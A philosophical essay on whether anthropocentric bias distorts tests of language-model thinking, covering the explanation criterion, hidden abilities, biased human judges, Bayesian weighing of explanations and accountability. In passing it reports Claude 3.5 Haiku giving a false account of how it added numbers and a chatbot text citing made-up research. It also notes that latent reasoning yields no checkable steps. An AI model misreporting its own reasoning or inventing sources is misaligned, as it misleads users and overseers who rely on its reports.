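In 2013 the philosopher Cameron Buckner coined "anthropofabulation" for a bias in comparisons between people and other animals. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe it as combining human-centred definitions of psychological terms with an exaggerated view of human abilities. Someone with this bias might define explaining one's reasoning by what a careful person does at their best, assume that people generally do it, and mark a machine down for falling short. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of how it added numbers looks bad by that standard, but more ordinary when compared with the people who said that a useless hint had helped them with Maier's cords.

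*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes how the same bias could affect tests of grammar. Linguists distinguish what speakers know about their language from what they actually say, and they excuse a tired speaker's slips. The comparison is unfair if a researcher excuses people's slips but counts every slip by a model. The researcher could either discount the model's errors too when they have incidental causes, or test people under matching conditions and count their errors.

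When we compare how accurately people and models report their reasoning, we similarly have to choose whether to measure them at their best or in ordinary use. It would be unfair to compare a person thinking aloud during a long multiplication with a model explaining an answer it has already given.

In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro accuses Loru and colleagues of a double standard in a 2025 study of how people and six language models judged the credibility of news sources. The models agreed with expert ratings 85 to 97 per cent of the time, while people without expertise did no better than chance. Yet the study called the models' success an illusion of knowledge because they relied on associations between words, and said that the people used different and less consistent indicators. Gilestro is right that the wording is lopsided. It is still reasonable to ask whether the models assessed the sources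 or had picked up other people's opinions of them in training, though one could ask the same about a person who says that a famous newspaper is reliable.

### When a test hides an ability

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that a system which fails a test must lack the ability the test is supposed to measure. For example, a student who knows the answers may fail an exam because she is nervous.

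Their clearest example comes from Hu and Frank, who tested whether language models are sensitive to grammar. In one version, they asked a model which of two sentences was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". In the other, they only compared the probabilities the model gave to the two sentences. Models often did better in the second version. A model could give the grammatical sentence a higher probability and still do badly when asked about grammar.

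The explanation criterion also requires an extra skill, since the system must both reason and talk about its reasoning. Millière and Rathkopf can set aside the question about grammar because being sensitive to grammar is different from commenting on it. But the dispute over premise (2) is about whether reasoning and explaining are separate in this way. Siegel would say they are, because of cases like the post office clerk, while Brandom ties the grasp of a concept to the practice of giving reasons. So the grammar experiment shows how a demand for explicit answers could hide an ability, but it cannot refute the premise.

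Unequal preparation can also distort a comparison. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at making verbs agree with distant subjects in complicated sentences, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had not. The models did as well as people or better when Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in their prompts, even on sentences more complicated than any the people had seen. Practice may matter for explanations too. After GPT-4o was trained to describe how much weight it gave different factors in its choices, its descriptions became more accurate.

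It can be hard to decide which of a test's demands are extra to the ability being tested. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that models could solve letter puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did worse, which they took as evidence that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that the new puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool such as a program. One could excuse almost any failure this way. The excuse is convincing only if the model succeeds without the extra demand, or if examining its internal workings shows that the demand caused the failure.

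Some models can also reason for longer without writing more. Geiping and colleagues built one that can revise its internal state many times before it answers. They gave it a sentence about someone who makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and has to buy larger jars "because the ___ were too big". The model preferred "jars" after a few revisions and "glow sticks" after more. The extra processing improved the answer but produced no written steps that anyone could check. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) questions the assumption that language models must reason in natural language, although it accepts that human-centred assumptions are often useful.

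Millière and Rathkopf also object to "mechanistic chauvinism", the view that a machine lacks real competence if it succeeds by a method that people do not use. They contrast a table of memorised sums with a general method of addition that differs from ours, and argue that a network with the general method can count as competent. This is a good answer to the claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku cannot really add because it uses parallel routes. But the argument does not show that the model thinks, since a pocket calculator also has a general method.

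Millière and Rathkopf argue that we can use human abilities to decide what to look for first, but not to determine what every thinker must have. This is their answer to the objection that we have no other standard, since humans are the only undisputed examples of thinkers who use language. If we define an ability as something that only neurons can produce, silicon machines lack it by definition and no experiment could show otherwise. Searle would deny that he was merely excluding machines by definition, because he had an argument for why biology matters. But his case then depends entirely on that argument, and machines' poor test results don't strengthen it.

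### Three demands on a criterion

Gilestro, a neurobiologist, thinks that some critics of AI are in a "mimicry trap". They admit that a system performs well but call its performance mere imitation, and they would do so whatever it did. To stay out of the trap, he argues, a critic should offer a criterion that meets three demands:

(i) Someone could in principle test it and measure the result.

(ii) It would also count as evidence of intelligence if a person or an animal met it.

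(iii) The critic states it before the results are in and accepts the outcome.

Gilestro illustrates the trap with Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved woman in eighteenth-century Boston who wrote accomplished poetry. According to Gilestro, printers refused her work because they did not believe an African woman could have written it, and eighteen prominent men questioned her before attesting that she had. Thomas Jefferson later conceded that the poems existed but denied that she was a poet. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing only the form of the mistake, and that the wrongs done to enslaved people have no parallel in debates about AI. Questioning a poet about her work can be reasonable, but it was unfair here because white poets did not routinely face such examinations and because nothing Wheatley said could have changed Jefferson's mind.

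Gilestro's demands concern intelligence, but they also make sense for a criterion of thinking. The explanation criterion is testable once its defender says what kind of account a thinker must give. An expert can check a justification, and an experimenter can check a report of how the thinker reached its answer, for example by planting a hint and seeing whether the report mentions it. A requirement that the system "really" grasp its reasons cannot be tested until someone says what would count as evidence of it.

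It is hard to set one standard for both people and machines. Most adults would often fail a test that required a complete and accurate report of their reasoning process. If any reasonable justification were enough, most adults would pass, but so would current language models on many questions. A standard in between, such as a minimum rate of accurate reports on an agreed set of tasks, might separate people from models. However, experiments on the two have used different tasks and scoring, so the existing results do not provide such a rate. Any standard that requires words would also exclude infants and people with severe aphasia.

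In 1977, psychologists were already distinguishing people's explanations of their answers from accurate reports of how they reached them, so critics did not invent this distinction to keep machines out. Critics may still seem to have changed the criterion, because some people used to say that computers could not explain their answers, and the complaint now is that language models' explanations do not report what happened inside the model. Gilestro accepts that a single revision of a test can be reasonable. Critics could show good faith by saying now how accurate a model's reports would have to be, and on which tasks.

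The main objection to Gilestro's first demand is that a claim about what thinking is could be true even if nobody can test for it. He answers with Ockham's razor, the principle that we should not assume more things than we need. Electrons are invisible, but they affect what we should expect to observe. A hidden "essence" of intelligence with no such effect only protects a verdict the critic had already reached. This reply is strong against someone who invents a property just to exclude machines, but weaker against consciousness, which we have reason to believe in from our own case. Gilestro says that his argument does not cover consciousness, so someone who holds, like Searle, that thought requires consciousness could accept the argument about intelligence and still doubt that machines think.

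### An experiment on biased judges

*A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (Cun, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people's opinions of AI affect how they judge its arguments. The researchers asked 129 students to rate the logical argument in two short Chinese texts from 1 to 5. Both texts were about family education and Chinese children's lack of critical thinking. A student had written one, and the chatbot Wenxin Yiyan had written the other. The researchers did not say which was which, but about nine in ten participants guessed correctly when asked.

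| Students | AI text | Human text |
|---|---|---|
| 80 who first heard a lecture on logical argument | 3.46 | 3.78 |
| 49 who did not | 3.56 | 4.20 |

The researchers found only the second group's difference statistically significant. They think prejudice affected the ratings, because students who preferred the human text tended to overlook its weak reasoning. Those who preferred the AI text missed that it cited made-up research.

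But the human text may just have been better. Both groups saw only this one pair of texts, and the researchers did not vary what students believed about who wrote them. A better test would give everyone the same text and tell half of them that a person wrote it and the other half that an AI did.

In a follow-up survey, 233 students rated two texts in the same way and answered questions about AI writing. Cun and colleagues report that students' opinions of AI's logic influenced their ratings. But in the published averages, students who preferred the AI text rated AI's logic 3.46 out of 6, while those who preferred the human text rated it 3.76. Unless the columns are mislabelled, this is the opposite of what prejudice against AI would produce. The study is therefore weak evidence that people judge arguments more harshly when they think a machine wrote them, though they may well do so.

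### Why a model's explanations may be weaker evidence

Someone who rejects the explanation criterion can still hold that a good explanation is weaker evidence of thought from a language model than from a person. Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that models train on a large share of everything people have written, so a system that merely parroted this material could seem intelligent. They add that models also produce text that is not in their training data, so parroting cannot fully explain their output. But a model has trained on so many human explanations that we might expect it to produce fluent ones whether or not it thinks.

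Similarly, antibodies in the blood can be good evidence that someone has had a disease, but they are much weaker evidence if a vaccine could have produced them. A doctor who takes this into account is not being unfair to vaccinated patients.

Some invented figures show how large the difference can be. Suppose that half of 1,000 systems think, and that we ask each system to explain an answer. If 90 per cent of the thinkers and 5 per cent of the non-thinkers explain their answers well, the thinkers give 450 good explanations and the non-thinkers give 25. The probability that a system which explains well is a thinker is then 450 / (450 + 25), or about 95 per cent. Now suppose that training on human explanations allows 80 per cent of the non-thinkers to explain well. They then give 400 good explanations, and the probability falls to 450 / (450 + 400), or about 53 per cent.

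The same method gives the probability that a system thinks when it does *not* explain itself well. All the figures in this table are invented, and the probability that the system thinks is always 50 per cent before anyone asks it to explain itself.

| Kind of system | Thinkers who explain well | Non-thinkers who explain well | Probability of thought after a good explanation | Probability of thought after none |
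|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has not learned from human explanations | 90% | 5% | 95% | 10% |
| Has learned from human explanations | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| Cannot use language | 0% | 0% | Does not arise | 50% |

The last row applies to lions and AlphaZero. Neither could explain its reasoning in words even if it did think, so the lack of an explanation does not change the probability that it thinks. It would be stronger evidence against thought in an adult who talked easily about everything else but could never give a reason for anything.

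This way of weighing evidence is compatible with E2, because the same rule applies to every system and only the circumstances differ. It also does not support premise (2). A good explanation from a language model may barely raise the probability that the model thinks, but it does not lower that probability.

The strength of a good explanation as evidence of thought depends on how often a system that learned from other people's explanations would explain well *without* thinking. Children also learn to explain things by listening to other people, and nobody discounts their explanations for that reason. But we know of no adults who converse normally and do not think, and we have other evidence that people think. The 80 per cent figure for language models is a guess, and the argument depends heavily on it.

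The share of non-thinkers that could explain an answer probably varies with the question. Many textbooks explain why 7 × 8 is 56, so a non-thinking model might do so almost every time. If only 20 per cent of non-thinkers could explain the answer to an unfamiliar problem, compared with about 90 per cent of thinkers, a good explanation would raise the probability of thought from 50 to about 82 per cent.

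Gilestro discusses a 2026 study in which an AI system built on Google's Gemini worked on 700 open problems from a collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions. It found apparently new solutions to five of them, and the researchers checked its reasoning for signs of unintended copying from earlier work. Such checks make copying a less likely explanation. But ordinary theorem-proving programs can also find new proofs, and few people believe those programs think, so even a new proof doesn't settle whether a system thinks.

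Asking many familiar questions does not solve the problem. In the second row of the table, a good explanation multiplies the odds of thought by 0.9 / 0.8, or 1.125. Ten good explanations would multiply them by about 3.2, raising the probability from 50 to 76 per cent, if the explanations were independent. They are not, because a non-thinking model that can explain one textbook sum can probably explain the next. The answer to a single unfamiliar question may be better evidence than an hour of fluent answers to familiar ones.

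Gilestro accepts that how a system came about is evidence about what it is. He imagines finding an existing language model, with the same behaviour and internal workings, on a probe from another planet. He thinks many people would then be more willing to call it intelligent. Those people would have a good reason if we also knew that its makers had never seen a human explanation, because the model could not have copied its explanations from humans.

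The opposite mistake is to conclude that people must think as language models do because both produce similar explanations. *LLMorphism* (2026) warns against inferring a similar kind of mind from similar language alone. People predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned, but they also have bodies, feelings and a childhood. Even when a person and a model give equally false accounts of their reasoning, the errors may have different causes.

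### Explanations for the sake of accountability

People also need explanations from machines for a reason unrelated to whether the machines think. If a bank's program rejects a loan application, the applicant needs to know why in order to correct a mistake or challenge an unfair rule. A simple program could report that the applicant scored 580 points and needed 600. This might be an accurate process report, but nobody would conclude from it that the program thinks. A loan officer who refuses to give a reason has treated the applicant badly, but has probably still thought about the application.

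Philosophers disagree about whether machines should have to explain more than people do. In 2019 John Zerilli and colleagues argued that critics often hold automated decisions to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how well people can explain their own decisions. Buckner makes a similar charge about the standards for having a mind, while Zerilli and colleagues are concerned with what we should demand of decisions. They think automated decisions should normally be justified in the way we accept from people, by giving reasons for the decision rather than describing the machinery that produced it.

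Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh have since defended a double standard, arguing that in some situations, including some in automated transport, we should require more transparency from an algorithm than from a person. One reason to do so is that the same program may make thousands of decisions, so a single hidden fault can harm many people. Another is that engineers can often inspect and repair a program in ways that are impossible with a loan officer. But a strict transparency rule might lead a bank to replace an accurate program with an officer whose prejudices are harder to detect.

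Neither position depends on whether algorithms think. A law that required a bank's program to explain every refusal, but exempted its human staff, would not imply that only the staff think.
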